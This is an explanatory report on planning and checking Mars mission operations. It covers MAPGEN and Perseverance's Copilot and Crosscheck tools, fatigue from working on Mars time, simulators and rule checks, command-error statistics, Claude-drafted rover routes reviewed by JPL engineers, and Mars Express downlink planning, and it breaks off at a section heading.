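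Bresina and Morris work through a conflict from the rover mission. An operator tried to add a reading with the APXS, a spectrometer on the rover's arm that identifies chemical elements. The new reading had to come before a second APXS reading, which would be followed by a session with the Mössbauer spectrometer, another instrument on the arm. MAPGEN had already put the step that switched on the Mössbauer spectrometer before a communication pass, because the two could not overlap. That left too little time before the pass for the new reading and the steps that had to follow it.

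In the mission's own model, this conflict contained 49 links. Bresina and Morris had simplified the model for their research by removing levels of detail that planning did not need, which reduced the conflict to 30 links. They then labelled each link by its source, such as a scientist's request, the planner's ordering choice, an operator's pin or the internal structure of an activity. The program could merge neighbouring links from the same source. For example, it replaced nine links describing the steps within the new APXS reading with a single minimum duration of 31,159 seconds, or about 8 hours 39 minutes. The final explanation had nine links.

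This kind of compression typically made conflicts in the mission's original model about ten times smaller. A conflict of 300 links would still have 30, which is a lot to read in the middle of a planning shift. But the labels help by identifying the planner's own decisions, which an operator is least likely to guess. The operator probably knew how long an APXS reading took and what order the scientists had asked for. But the planner had decided to put the Mössbauer step before the pass, and it may have been possible to reverse that decision.

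Bresina and Morris also restated conflicts in terms of available time. The program would tell the operator that a group of activities needs more time than the gap between two fixed points allows, rather than reporting a loop with a negative length. They wanted the program to also recommend a change that would preserve the operator's original intent.

A merged link in the compressed summary may itself be hard to understand, so Bresina and colleagues proposed letting operators expand any part of the summary again. They concentrated on conflicts that arise as soon as an activity's constraints come into force, before the planner has tried any particular position. Other failures have no single loop to display. Suppose the only free time for a 40-minute observation is two 30-minute gaps. The total time is sufficient, and the planner has to try each gap to discover that the observation doesn't fit.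 A full explanation has to combine both failures, and a long search may produce many more.

The research used a standalone copy of MAPGEN and real rover problems translated into the simplified model. It shows that conflicts from the mission could be made much shorter, but counting links does not show whether operators under time pressure would have understood the shorter versions.

### What operators still could not do

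Operators sometimes wanted to work with a plan that was temporarily invalid. For example, they might want to add a long drive to a crowded afternoon and then decide what to move or remove. MAPGEN did not allow this, because EUROPA could not propagate times through a plan that contained a contradiction. Active enforcement, constrained moves and the other editing aids all required a consistent plan. The developers designed a way to switch individual constraints off and on, but never got the chance to implement it.

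Another admitted shortcoming was that operators could not state preferences about time. They could partly work around this by tightening and loosening the hard constraints until the plan looked right, but that took too long to be practical. The reference schedule offered a limited way to favour particular start times. Bresina, Khatib and McGann (2006), in *Mission Operations Planning with Preferences*, later tested methods that searched for better plans without examining every possibility, since operators would not wait long for an answer.

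Users also wanted to protect part of a plan from changes and to ask about trade-offs. Bresina and colleagues list questions that would be natural in an approval meeting, such as what the team would have to give up to drive further, or which parts of a panorama would fit if the whole did not. In MAPGEN, an operator had to answer these by removing activities and trying again, so the answer covered only the alternatives the operator had thought of. The developers hoped to extend the program to present several substantively different plans, which would have given the people at the meeting a real choice.

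### Copilot and Crosscheck on Perseverance

In their 2007 article, Bresina and Morris said that lessons from MAPGEN had influenced M-SLICE, the ground system then planned for the mission that became Curiosity. But Agrawal and colleagues describe the Spirit and Opportunity mission as the only NASA rover mission before Perseverance to have used automated scheduling of this kind. On the others, people arranged the activities by hand.

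*Ground and Onboard Automated Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission* (Yelamanchili, Rabideau and colleagues, 2021) reports that Copilot, Perseverance's ground scheduler, was in daily use by March 2021, about a month after landing. Its tasks include working out when the rover should be awake and when to heat its parts. This is tedious to do by hand because the choices affect one another. The rover uses more power when awake than its generator supplies, so the battery charges only during sleep. The heating an activity needs also depends on the time of day.

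Copilot uses the same priority-order search as the rover's later onboard planner. This search is much simpler than MAPGEN's because it never backtracks. The developers chose it because the computing available on board was several thousand times slower than a typical laptop. They wanted operators to become familiar with the search on the ground before it ran on the rover.

This simplicity also makes failures easier to explain. When Copilot cannot place an activity, the cause is the activity's own constraints, the limits on the whole plan, or the activities it has already placed. Crosscheck displays the partial schedule at the step where the activity failed. It reports clashes between time windows and unmet conditions, such as when an activity requires the drill to be stowed and no earlier activity stows it. In other cases, suitable times exist, but the activity would use too much energy or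 power, interrupt a required sleep period, or need a heater when the heater may not run.

A sample screen from Crosscheck lists ten uses of energy before 08:50 on one morning. Heating for driving used about 232 watt-hours and heating for the arm about 162, together more than 90% of the listed total. The scheduler had added both heating periods itself. Without this list, a scientist whose observation had failed for lack of energy might have started by looking for another team's photograph to remove.

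The list can also mislead because it includes every activity that used energy earlier in the plan, even if the battery has since recharged completely. Removing an activity that came before a full recharge would not help, and Agrawal and colleagues planned to filter these activities out.

Crosscheck's conflicts have at most three members, far fewer than MAPGEN's, but the two systems count different things. MAPGEN's conflicts traced a chain of individual links through the plan, including the planner's earlier decisions. Crosscheck counts types of constraint on one activity and takes the positions of earlier activities as given. If a photograph fails because it must follow a drive that ends late, the user has to look at the drive as well to find out why. The full chain may be just as long as in MAPGEN, but the user can follow it one step at a time.

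Agrawal and colleagues write that MAPGEN, unlike Crosscheck, did not explicitly indicate why it could not achieve a result. According to Bresina and colleagues, MAPGEN did produce a reason, but only its developers could use it. The effect on an operator preparing for the approval meeting was much the same in either case.

Crosscheck still requires some knowledge of how the scheduler works. Users without a background in scheduling found terms such as "valid intervals" unfamiliar, and they needed to know that Copilot places activities in order of priority. Someone who assumes it schedules the day from morning to evening could read a correct failure note and then change an activity that Copilot had not yet tried to place.

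## Fitting planning and approval into a Mars rover's day

Spirit and Opportunity ran on solar power and slept at night, so the team on Earth had from late afternoon on Mars until the next morning to study the new data, agree on each plan and turn it into commands.

On the invented rover day, the communication pass ends at 15:55 and the next sol's work starts at 09:30, which leaves 17 hours and 35 minutes on a Martian clock, or about 18 Earth hours. The real turnaround was similar, and *Choosing Mars-Time* (Bass and colleagues, 2004) gives 19 hours for the process as planned. Mishkin and Laubach (2006), in *From Prime to Extended Mission*, note that the same job had traditionally taken weeks on deep-space missions.

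### From data to commands

The data took about 30 minutes to arrive, but the transfer could happen at different times within a longer window, so the schedule allowed for the latest case. A 10-hour downlink shift analysed the data and recommended what the rover should do next. Two 10-hour uplink shifts then turned the recommendations into commands. The three shifts add up to 30 hours, and a Martian day is less than 25, so they must have overlapped by more than five hours in total. The published figures don't fully agree, since Hazelrig and colleagues describe two teams covering 16 hours.

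Engineers first assessed the rover, while scientists studied the new images and made requests. The Science Operations Working Group meeting settled the scientific goals for the sol. One operator, the Tactical Activity Planner, then had to build a plan that met them. *My first day roving on Mars* is a new operator's account of doing this with specialists in the instruments, heating and driving. By then the job also included integrating the command sequences.

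The approval meeting came next, followed by the work of writing, checking and sending the commands.

Several people could hold up a plan. Engineers could advise against a drive if the rover's data looked worrying. The operator, who had to sign off on the plan's validity, could refuse. The scientists and specialists at the approval meeting could demand changes, and a failed check could later send the commands back for repair. Objections took more work to address as the hours passed. Moving a photograph meant an edit in MAPGEN before approval, but afterwards it meant rewriting and retesting commands with less time left.

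Activity planning had to fit between the science discussion and sequence writing. The operator couldn't finish a plan until the scientists had chosen their targets, and the sequence writers needed an approved plan to work from. If the data came late or the science discussion ran over, the operator was likely to lose planning time, because the commands still had to be ready by morning. The staffing plan included four hours of margin for delays of all kinds.

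Reviewers at the approval meeting could examine only part of the plan. If the meeting lasted an hour and the plan had 900 low-level activities, they would have had four seconds for each. They could discuss which observations to include and in what order, but they had to rely on MAPGEN and the later checks for the small steps.

### What the meetings settled

Curiosity's engineers based its daily process on the one for Spirit and Opportunity. *Productivity Challenges for Mars Rover Operations* (Gaines, Doran and colleagues, 2016) lists the six meetings in a Curiosity planning day and what each covers.

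| Meeting | What the team reviews or decides |
|---|---|
| Tactical Activity Coordination Tagup | The rover's health, and what the scientists need from the people who plan drives and arm work |
| Science Operations Working Group | Whether the combined plan fits the available time, energy and data volume, and what to shorten or drop if it doesn't |
| Activity Plan Approval Meeting | Significant changes since the last meeting, a final resource check, and official approval of the plan |
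| Master / Submaster Walkthrough | Whether the top-level command sequences coordinate the activities correctly |
| Sequence Report Walkthrough | The integrated commands, and what to do about any flight-rule issues |
| Command Approval Meeting | Final checks, and permission to send the commands |

At the second meeting, the team does much of the bargaining over what to leave out of the plan. It officially approves the plan at the third, where reviewers mostly look at what has changed. An objection to the whole idea of the day's plan would come late at the third meeting and even later at the fourth, when the team is already reading sequences, and only some of them.

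People make other decisions before the planning day begins. A separate group looks about a week ahead and gives the daily team a "skeleton" plan, with the main objective for the sol and guidelines on how much time, energy and data volume to use. Experienced staff also leave out requests they expect to be too complicated. Gaines and colleagues found that a significant amount of this pruning never appears in the mission's reports, so even a complete set of minutes would understate how many options people had rejected.

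Gaines and colleagues followed three Curiosity campaigns, covering 67 sols in all, and describe one problem that daily planning caught and some that it probably missed. At a site called Pahrump Hills, the team discovered during daily planning that its objectives conflicted with high-priority observations of a comet passing Mars. The longer-range plan had not allowed for this conflict, and the team lost three sols by postponing the Pahrump Hills work.

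On another campaign, some laser observations missed their targets, and the team had to retake images because of the lighting. Those activities had passed all six meetings. The lighting problem resembles the mast's shadow in the invented rover day, but we can't tell from a bad picture whether a reviewer could reasonably have foreseen the problem.

### Smaller plans to meet the deadline

The time available for planning also limited what the Curiosity team put into its plans. Staff had to judge how much activity they could develop and validate before the uplink. The rover's computer was in use for 12% less time per sol under two-sol plans than under single-sol plans, and 15% less under three-sol plans. Gaines and colleagues think this is probably because the team could develop only so much in one shift.

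Three of the 67 sols were "runout" sols, when the rover did very little because the team had no time to develop activities for them. Across the three campaigns, the rover had enough spare energy and unproductive waking time for an estimated 204 more hours of campaign work, or about three hours per sol. Limited planning time was part of the cause, but the team also often lacked the end-of-drive images it needed to choose new targets.

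So teams planned fewer activities when time was short. This is a sensible way to protect review, because a team that plans 20 activities carefully is safer than one that plans 30 and skims them. But the observations left out are easy to overlook, because approval meetings consider only what was proposed. We also can't tell from the smaller plans whether reviewers checked the remaining activities as thoroughly as they would have with more time.

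### Living on Mars time

A team that follows a rover's day must start work about 39 minutes later every day. Someone who starts at noon on Monday starts at 12:39 on Tuesday and 13:18 on Wednesday. After about 37 days, the start time is back to noon. The Spirit and Opportunity teams worked this way for the 90 sols of each rover's nominal mission.

Managers had compared Mars time with other schedules before landing. They scored each option out of 1,000 points, with 400 for achieving the full mission return and 100 each for staff morale and other human factors. Mars time did well because it let the team command the rover every sol and left more time for dealing with problems. The main alternative was a single shift of up to eight hours at fixed Earth times, which would have left the rover without a ground team for as much as 16 hours a day. Mars time scored worse on sustainability, and they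 judged that a team could keep it up for only about 30 sols.

Specialists at NASA's Ames Research Center recommended no more than four Mars-time shifts in a row, followed by several days off. One operations team worked four days on and three off, but another worked seven on and seven off. Staff who already lived near JPL found the schedule harder than the scientists who had moved there for the mission, because the local staff also had families to look after and daytime meetings to attend. Some came in on their days off. Bass and colleagues, who worked on the mission, add that people treated Mars time as a "badge of honor", which made it hard to refuse.

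They report that one tired team member walked into a wall and another fell asleep at a freeway on-ramp. They caution that such incidents also happen in other jobs with long night shifts, so Mars time may not have been the only cause. SpaceNews quoted Jim Rice, a scientist on the team, as saying that most of his colleagues were averaging four to five hours of sleep a night, but that he was loving every minute of it.

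A NASA study, *The Effects of the Mars Exploration Rovers (MER) Work Schedule Regime* (DeRoshia, Colletti and Mallis, 2008), gives better evidence than these anecdotes, though its sample was small. The researchers recruited 30 volunteers from the roughly 250 mission staff. The volunteers wore wrist devices that recorded their movements from before the landings until as late as the end of April 2004, and kept sleep logs when they had time. The researchers analysed sleep in 22 people and daily activity rhythms in nine.

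During Mars-time operations, the nine volunteers worked longer shifts, slept less and spent less time in bed. They were less active overall, and their activity showed pronounced 12-hour rhythms on top of the usual daily cycle. They may not have been typical of the staff, and nine people are too few to support firm conclusions about rhythms. More importantly for this report, the study measured sleep, movement and how people felt, but not the errors they missed. Earlier research links lost sleep to mistakes at work in general, so tired reviewers probably missed more errors, but we have no estimate of how many more.

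Changing shifts in the middle of planning added a risk. Parke and Mishkin (2005), in *Best Practices in Shift Handover Communication*, note that accidents and errors have historically been more common around handovers. A sequence writer who comes on shift after the science discussion may know that a photograph is scheduled for 12:15 but not why, and could agree to a change that defeats the photograph's purpose. The original staffing plan had no overlap between the second uplink shift and the next downlink shift. Managers considered this unacceptable and arranged for key staff to hand over face to face at every change of shift.

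NASA was more cautious with Curiosity. It capped Mars time at three months and scheduled people for no more than four days in a row, according to Scientific American's *Step into the Twilight Zone*. The rover was behind schedule when the cap expired. Officials asked the team to vote on an extension, and the team refused.

### From 19 hours to about six

Each of the rover missions has planned faster as it went on.

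| Mission | When | Planning time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spirit and Opportunity | Landing, 2004 | 19 hours, as planned | Bass and colleagues |
| Spirit and Opportunity | Start of extended mission, 2004 | 8 hours on average | Bass and colleagues |
| Curiosity | Landing, 2012 | 16 hours in two shifts | Gaines and colleagues |
| Curiosity | Sol 780, 2014 | 10 hours in one shift | Gaines and colleagues |
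| Curiosity | Sol 949, 2015 | 9.5 hours | Gaines and colleagues |
| Curiosity | 2020 | 7 hours, one team | Hazelrig and colleagues |
| Perseverance | Goal for landing, 2021 | 5 hours | Hazelrig and colleagues |
| Perseverance | Early 2025 | 6.5 hours on average | Waldram |

By March 2025, single-sol plans for Perseverance took less than six hours on average. The figures may not all be measured from the same starting point, and some are averages while others are targets or nominal lengths, but the drop within each mission is far too large to come from these differences.

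An automatic planner cannot explain most of the drop in planning time. Spirit and Opportunity had MAPGEN throughout the period in which planning time fell from 19 hours to eight, and Curiosity's team cut its time by more than half while arranging activities by hand. Bass and colleagues credit better automation in general, more training and growing expertise. The teams also built up reusable command sequences, so the tenth panorama needed much less work than the first.

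Some of this progress was lost with each new rover. Curiosity's planning day started at 16 hours, although Spirit and Opportunity had cut theirs to eight hours eight years earlier. Perseverance's developers set aside most of Curiosity's ground tools and processes and had to build new ones. Four months before landing, packaging one set of commands still took them at least two hours, which left at most three hours of a five-hour planning day for everything else.

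Curiosity's engineers shortened the daily shift partly by moving work out of it. Scientists start on the skeleton plan a day early, and when the rover is staying in one place, they can prepare detailed activities before the planning shift begins. However, if the new data are unexpected, some or all of that preparation may be useless. Staff told Gaines and colleagues that they might then have to start over and often achieved less.

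Perseverance uses the same approach, with a look-ahead plan for the next three to five sols and a library of ready-made groups of activities. On Curiosity, the science and engineering teams work on their own parts of the plan, and one person combines them before the meeting. Perseverance doesn't need this step. *COCPIT*, by Deliz, Connell and colleagues, describes the shared editor in which its teams all work on one plan at the same time. Software continuously checks the plan's constraints, so a scientist who adds a long observation can see at once if it clashes with the drive.

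Planning time fell by about another hour after the rover took over part of the scheduling, according to Hazelrig and colleagues. The ground software was also changing then, so it is unclear how much of that hour the onboard planner saved. Managers watched shift length closely during the changeover and would have reconsidered using the new system if several single-sol plans in a row had taken 8 to 8.5 hours.

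Perseverance's planning day still includes command approval, flight-rule checks and sequence production, but preparing a plan for these steps now takes less effort.

Teams use much of the saved time to wait for fresher data. A team that needs six hours instead of ten can wait four hours longer for the rover's latest images before it starts. On some sols, the previous sol's data arrive too late or are too incomplete for the team to plan a full day. This happened on 18% of sols in Perseverance's first science campaign, 39% in its second and 42% in its third, according to *Evolution of the Mars 2020 Perseverance Rover's Strategic Planning Process* (Sun, Sholes and colleagues, 2024).

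These changes could make review better or worse. A single shift removes the handover in the middle of planning, and people who sleep at night should notice more. Reviewers also judge the plan against more recent data. But there is less time for anyone to reconsider it. With shared editing, there may also be no one person who built the whole plan and can explain every part of it, as a MAPGEN operator could. The editor gives scientists a place to record why they want an observation, which should help if they fill it in.

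### Did MAPGEN raise science return by 20 to 40 percent?

The best-known number about MAPGEN is an estimate that it increased the rovers' science return by 20 to 40 percent. SpaceNews published it early in the rovers' mission. The article attributes the estimate to mission personnel, but it was relayed by Kanna Rajan, who led the MAPGEN project, and his team. The article does not say how many people gave an estimate, how they made it or what they compared MAPGEN with.

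The natural comparison for MAPGEN is an operator who plans by hand in APGEN, but the gain depends on how much time and practice the operator has. Suppose the operator fits ten observations into a sol before the deadline, and MAPGEN allows 13, a gain of 30 percent. If the same operator could fit 12 by hand with two more hours, or after six months of practice, the gain would be only about 8 percent. Counting observations also gives a routine picture of the sky the same weight as the spectrometer reading the scientists most wanted.

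The mission could have run a fair test by giving two operators the same requests and deadline, one using MAPGEN and the other APGEN alone, and asking scientists to rank the plans without knowing which tool produced each. Nothing in the SpaceNews account suggests that anyone did this.

Some gain is plausible, because MAPGEN saved work in the part of the day when operators had least time. But Curiosity's experience is a reason to doubt the upper end of the range. Its team left about three hours of possible work per sol unused, mainly because data arrived late and commands were laborious to write and validate. MAPGEN could not have helped with either problem. The estimate is best read as the impression of users who liked the program, reported by its builders.

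## Checking a plan with rule checkers and simulators

After the operator builds a plan and the people at the meeting approve it, the team must still check whether the commands will do what the plan describes. Teams use rule checks, simulations and group readings of the commands, and run the less demanding checks while the plan is still a draft.

### What each check covers

The drive in the invented rover day would go through four kinds of check.

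| Check | What goes in | What it reports | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule check | Activities or commands, plus the encoded rules | Broken rules and malformed commands | Valid commands that do the wrong thing |
| Resource simulation | Activities with estimated durations and energy use | Predicted battery charge and data volume | Errors in the estimates |
| Flight software simulation | The commands and the rover's last known state | Predicted telemetry, including faults | Differences between the simulated Mars and the real one |
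| Human walkthrough | The plan, the commands and the other checks' results | Mismatches with what the team wanted | Details that people skim, and facts that nobody on the team knows |

The simplest rule checks look at one command at a time. *Command Errors* lists the usual ones: whether the command exists, whether it has the right number and type of values, whether those values are within range, and whether the mission has approved it for use. A range check will probably stop a drive command if someone types 3,000 metres instead of 30, but 40 is also a valid value, and would send the rover ten metres past its target.

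Rule checks also raise false alarms, because engineers prefer an unnecessary warning to a missed error. Before a flight software upgrade on Curiosity, operators got false warnings that their sequences were for the wrong version. After the upgrade, the same warning was correct, but an operator who had dismissed it every day for weeks could easily have dismissed it again.

A resource simulation adds up the estimated resource use of each activity and shows the team that a third photograph would leave the battery at 180 watt-hours. It does not check whether those estimates are accurate. This kind of model produced the over-cautious battery predictions for Perseverance.

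Running the real flight software on a computer on Earth imitates the rover much more closely. *Simple Planner on Mars2020 Ground Software* (Connell, Reich and colleagues, 2025) describes SSim, the simulator that Perseverance's team has used since landing. SSim is based on modules of the rover's own software. It starts from the rover's latest telemetry, so errors in the assumed starting state don't build up from one plan to the next. It simulates the activities, including any rescheduling on board, and produces output in the form the rover would send back, so reviewers can read a simulated day in much the same way as a real one.

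However, SSim's temperatures come entirely from predictions, and its energy model relies on a predicted battery charge. It can show how the software would respond to a cold motor only if it is given a low temperature for that motor.

JPL also has a full engineering model of Perseverance on Earth. Physical hardware avoids some of the simplifications of a software simulator, but it isn't always available. According to *Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026), engineers needed the test rover to test new driving software, but they had already taken motors out of it for a lifetime test. The project still sent the software to Mars in August 2025, but disabled the new features that engineers had not finished testing.

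A walkthrough is the only one of the four checks that compares the commands with what people wanted. But reviewers can find a problem and still decide to go ahead. On sol 1456, Perseverance's operators noticed that a rock called Great Mountain was more uneven than the guidelines for the drill allowed. The scientists were very interested in it, so the team accepted the risk. The drill's stabilisers slipped early on, and the rover never ground down the patch of rock that the scientists wanted.

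The team took a similar risk on sol 1565 with a small rock that looked likely to rotate. The rock moved and the drilling stopped with a fault, but by then the rover had ground deep enough for the patch to be useful. At Great Mountain, the operators had spotted the problem and the team had overruled the guideline, but someone counting failed activities would probably record it as an error that review had missed.

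### When the simulator shares the planner's mistake

A simulator that works correctly can still pass a bad plan if it uses the same wrong data as the planner. Suppose the planner's heating table lists 50 minutes to warm the wheel motors starting at 09:30, and the planner allows 60 to be safe. The rule checker confirms that the heating ends before the drive starts. The simulator uses the same table, calculates that the motors will be ready at 10:20, and passes the plan too. But on Mars that morning the motors need 80 minutes, so they are still too cold when the heating ends at 10:30. Rerunning the simulator with the same table would not reveal the error.

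Checks that share a faulty input can miss many more errors. If two checks each catch 90% of the faults they can detect, and they miss faults independently, then out of 100 faulty plans the first check leaves ten and the second leaves one. But if 20 of the 100 faults come from the heating table that both checks use, neither check catches those 20. They also miss about one of the other 80, so about 21 faulty plans get through. A third check using the same table would still miss the 20.

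Copilot shares its algorithms with the planner on board the rover, and SSim uses actual flight code. If the flight code has a bug, the team wants the simulator to have it too, so that the bug shows up on Earth. Shared estimates of temperature, energy and terrain cause trouble, but shared software does not.

During Perseverance's climb out of Jezero Crater in autumn 2024, numerous drives stopped with faults on a slope called Summerland Trail, where the ground had far less grip than expected. The rover's route planners had judged the slope simple to cross because it was only moderately steep, initially 15 to 20 degrees, and looked like loose ground that Perseverance and Curiosity had both driven over before.

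Maimone and colleagues don't report what simulations had predicted for these drives. But a simulator that assumed the same wheel grip as on the earlier, similar-looking ground would have matched the route planners' expectations. The rover's own check worked. It compared how far the wheels had turned with how far the cameras showed the rover had moved, and stopped the rover when the slip passed a limit. Nobody on Earth had that measurement before the drive. The drivers then moved to the northern side of the slope, where rocks poked through the surface, and got the rover up partly by driving it across the slope and in reverse.

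Assumptions can also be too cautious. When Perseverance landed, its self-driving software could not route the rover over ground tilted more than 16 degrees, a limit based on how a Curiosity test rover had coped with pure sand. This caused little trouble for three years, but for two months in 2024 the rover could not drive itself at all because the ground was too steep or too rocky. The team changed the limit after running simulations with many random variations.

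Onboard checks give false alarms as well. Perseverance tracks its own movement by following features in camera images, and on one 75-metre stretch the ground had so few visible features that the tracking failed 34 times. These failures made up 42% of all such failures on the mission, and they stopped two drives. For the next drive, the team switched off the usual response and required the tracking to work only once every 20 metres. According to the design specifications, the rover could still free itself after its wheels had turned through 20 metres without moving it forward, and the ground there had been firm. I think relaxing the check this way was reasonable, since the team had specific evidence of how much error the rover could tolerate.

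### The drives of 8 and 10 December 2025

Late in 2025 JPL tried these checks on routes planned with Anthropic's Claude models, which are vision-language models that take images as well as text. The models placed waypoints, the fixed locations where a rover takes up new instructions. Human drivers usually put waypoints no more than 100 metres apart.

JPL says the model analysed high-resolution images from orbit and slope data from elevation maps. It identified bedrock, boulder fields, sand ripples and other features, and generated a continuous path with waypoints. Before the uplink, engineers checked more than 500,000 telemetry variables in the virtual replica of the rover. Perseverance drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December.

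Anthropic, which developed Claude and so has an interest in its success, says JPL's engineers first gave the model data and experience from years of driving. By the company's account, Claude then built the path from ten-metre segments, criticised and revised its own waypoints, and wrote the commands in Rover Markup Language, a format that dates from the Spirit and Opportunity mission.

Anthropic also reports that the engineers who reviewed the route found it needed only minor changes. In the one change it describes, the rover drivers split the route more finely than Claude had at a narrow corridor with sand ripples on both sides. The drivers could see the ripples more clearly in images taken from the ground, which Claude had not been given.

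The drivers improved the route because they had better information about that spot. A second model checking the same orbital images might well have approved the original waypoints. The rover might have got through even if the drivers had not changed the corridor, and it is unclear whether the simulation had already passed the original waypoints.

JPL says the simulation was meant to ensure that the instructions were fully compatible with the rover's flight software, while Anthropic says it checked the rover's projected positions and predicted hazards along the route. These are different checks, because commands can be compatible with the software and still lead the rover into soft sand.

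The number of variables, 500,000, does not measure how well the simulation tested for hazards. One simulated drive produces many temperatures, currents, positions and status values, most of which are unrelated to whether a rock is in the way. If the simulated terrain came from the same orbital map as the route, a rock too small to appear on the map would be missing from both. An orbital map that JPL sent to Perseverance that month for another purpose had pixels 50 centimetres across, so a 30-centimetre rock would have covered less than one pixel.

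JPL's release says the model created the route without input from human route planners. That is a fair description of the draft, but people had a larger part in the drives. NASA's *Mapping Perseverance's Route With AI* shows that the mission's drivers set the first stretch of the 10 December drive, using images of the ground ahead. The map also marks "keep-in zones", the only areas where the rover's self-driving software was allowed to choose a path. Between waypoints, that software could steer around obstacles it detected.

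This makes it hard to say how good the waypoints were. A rover that avoids rocks by itself can complete a drive with mediocre waypoints, and a good route can fail on ground nobody could have judged from orbit. It would have been useful to have human drivers plan the same two drives from the same images, and other drivers review both sets of waypoints without knowing which set the humans had planned, but neither organisation reports such a comparison.

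JPL calls the drives a demonstration, and two successes can't establish a failure rate. If one in five routes made this way failed, two in a row would still succeed 64% of the time. Anthropic also reports that engineers expect the method to halve route-planning time. That estimate would have to include the time drivers spend comparing the route with ground images, which may be the slowest part of the review.

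As of October 2026, JPL does not appear to have reported another drive planned this way, so it is unclear whether the method has become part of routine planning.

### Errors that reached the spacecraft

JPL has also studied errors that get through the checks. *Managing the Risk of Command File Errors* (Meshkat and Bryant, 2013) gives JPL's definition of an error in a command file, which is a set of instructions sent to a spacecraft. The definition covers a mistake in a file that was sent, a mistake in preparing or delivering a file, and a failure to send a file that should have been sent, even if the error did no harm. These studies concern commands in general and don't separate machine-generated plans from plans that people wrote.

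*Analyzing human errors in flight mission operations* examined 1,580 anomaly reports from the Voyager and Magellan missions between 1977 and 1991 and classified 38% of the errors as human. That figure is a share of reported problems, so it doesn't measure how often operators made mistakes. According to NASA's *Lessons Learned* (2005), commanding problems on Mars Global Surveyor, Stardust, Mars Odyssey and Genesis later led JPL to review its whole uplink process, and the review produced nine recommendations.

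Meshkat's *The Art & Science of Managing Command File Errors* gives the most detailed figures. She correlated the number of errors in each month of a mission with several measures of the team's activity. A correlation of 1 means that two quantities rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship.

| Monthly measure | Correlation with command file errors |
|---|---|
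| Number of files sent | 0.57 |
| Novelty of the operations | 0.53 |
| Number of commands | 0.31 |
| Number of blocks of commands | 0.30 |
| Activity level of the flight team | 0.22 |

The number of files and the novelty of the work together accounted for about 40% of the variation in errors, and adding the other measures raised this only to about 50%. Novelty means unfamiliar work, such as the first months of a mission. NASA's *Europa Clipper Uses New Software Assurance Process* (2015) gives the example of hitting a comet.

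Meshkat's team used these results to build a simple forecasting tool. It treats every file as a separate trial with a small chance of error, and makes that chance 1.5 times as high in months with unfamiliar operations. In a hypothetical example, a team sends 40 routine files a month, each with a 1% chance of error. It should expect 0.4 errors and has a 33% chance of at least one. In an unfamiliar month with 80 files at 1.5% each, it should expect 1.2 errors and has a 70% chance of at least one.

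The same arithmetic makes a clean record less impressive. A team that sends ten routine files in a month has a 90% chance of making no errors, even if its checking hasn't improved. Meshkat notes that one real project's recent lack of errors might have been due to sending so few commands, and such repetitive ones.

A team that sends twice as many files will make about twice as many errors even if it checks every file equally well, so the correlations in the table don't show that a heavy workload makes reviewers careless. That would require a higher error rate per file in busy months, which these correlations can't show. The number of files and novelty also tended to rise together, with a correlation of 0.58, so their effects are difficult to separate. The flight team's activity level, the measure closest to workload, had the weakest link with errors.

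Meshkat analyzed the causes of errors with a Bayesian network, a model that links possible causes and calculates how likely each one is once others are known. For one project, the estimated error probability averaged 1.65%, with 1.84% in early phases and critical events and 0.78% while the spacecraft was cruising. When an operator's understanding was at fault and the mission's systems were not, the estimated chance that operations were highly complex was 78%, compared with 50% on average, and the chance that the operator had poor awareness of the situation was 50%, up from 22%.

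Inadequate simulation was also among the causes. In the model, the most likely reason for inadequate hardware simulation was that the equipment was hard to use (75%), ahead of poor fidelity (52%). A team that wants to catch more errors might therefore gain more from a test rover that is easier to use than from one that is more realistic. All these percentages depend on the links and probabilities that the model's builders chose, so they are weaker evidence than the counts of errors.

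Most of the errors that reviewers correct before uplink fall outside JPL's definition, and Meshkat doesn't say which checks caught them. Her results show roughly how errors vary with the amount and novelty of commanding, but we can't use them to compare how many errors a rule checker, a simulator and a walkthrough each prevented.

There is a similar gap for changes made after approval. *Command Errors* gives several reasons for such changes, including a new prediction of the spacecraft's state and a newly discovered risk. If the change is small, a team may skip some checks, and reviewers can concentrate on the lines that differ. This saves time, but a small edit can affect unchanged lines. If someone moves the invented drive from 10:30 to 10:10, only one number changes, but the heating now ends 20 minutes after the drive begins. Meshkat's figures don't separate files that changed late from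 the rest, so they don't show how often this kind of edit has caused an error.

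## Choosing among data downlink plans for Mars Express

Rule checkers and simulators show whether a plan is acceptable, but somebody still has to choose among the acceptable plans. The operators of Mars Express, a European Space Agency (ESA) orbiter that reached Mars in December 2003, made this choice every day or two when deciding which stored data the spacecraft should send to Earth. In February 2005 they began using a planner called MEXAR2, which drafted these downlink plans and let them compare alternatives.

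### How stored data gets lost

Mars Express has a fixed antenna and fixed instruments, so it can point either at Mars to observe or at Earth to transmit, and it has to store its data in between. Rabenau, Cesta and colleagues, in *Using an Artificial Intelligence Tool to Perform Science Data Downlink Planning*, describe a memory with separate stores, two for the camera and one for each other instrument. Each science store holds about two days of typical observations. Once it is full, new data overwrite the oldest. One instrument can therefore lose data while another's store is nearly empty.

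Engineers also need housekeeping data, which show the condition of the spacecraft. These data have their own stores and take precedence over science data. The spacecraft has to send the contents of each housekeeping store in a single uninterrupted transmission, called a dump, and can dump only one store at a time.

The capacity of the passes varies because the data rate ranges from 28 to 182 kilobits per second, depending on how far Mars is from Earth. The spacecraft produces an average of two to three gigabits of data a day, according to *MEXAR2 Support to Space Mission Planners* by Cesta, Cortellessa and colleagues. Sending 2.5 gigabits takes less than four hours at the highest rate and almost 25 hours at the lowest. Observations and maintenance also interrupt the passes, leaving windows of under 30 minutes to several hours.

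The operators don't know in advance exactly how much data there will be, because the instruments compress their data and the size of a compressed image depends on what is in it. For some instruments, the real volume can differ from the prediction by 10% or more.

### Planning the downlink in 2004

During the flight to Mars and the first checks in orbit, operators scheduled every data dump by hand. The operators soon gave this up because of the workload and the "unlimited potential for error", according to Rabenau and colleagues.

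They replaced it with a program written in Visual Basic. The operator entered how much data each instrument should send on a given day, and the program distributed the dumps among the available windows. But it did not consider when the instruments would produce the data, which largely determines whether a store overflows. The operator usually had to change these amounts several times and track the stores' contents in a spreadsheet to get a workable plan.

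The planning method also restricted scientific observations. Scientists originally had to plan them so that the spacecraft could send all new data within a day, although its data stores could hold about two days' worth. Rabenau and colleagues say this rule existed mostly because the downlink plan was difficult to generate.

*MEXAR2* (Cesta, Cortellessa and colleagues, 2006) reports that a team worked on the downlink problem continuously during the first six months at Mars. The team was seriously overloaded and often had to work overtime. It was also satisfied with a single workable plan, which is understandable if each plan took several rounds of manual changes.

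### How MEXAR2 builds a plan

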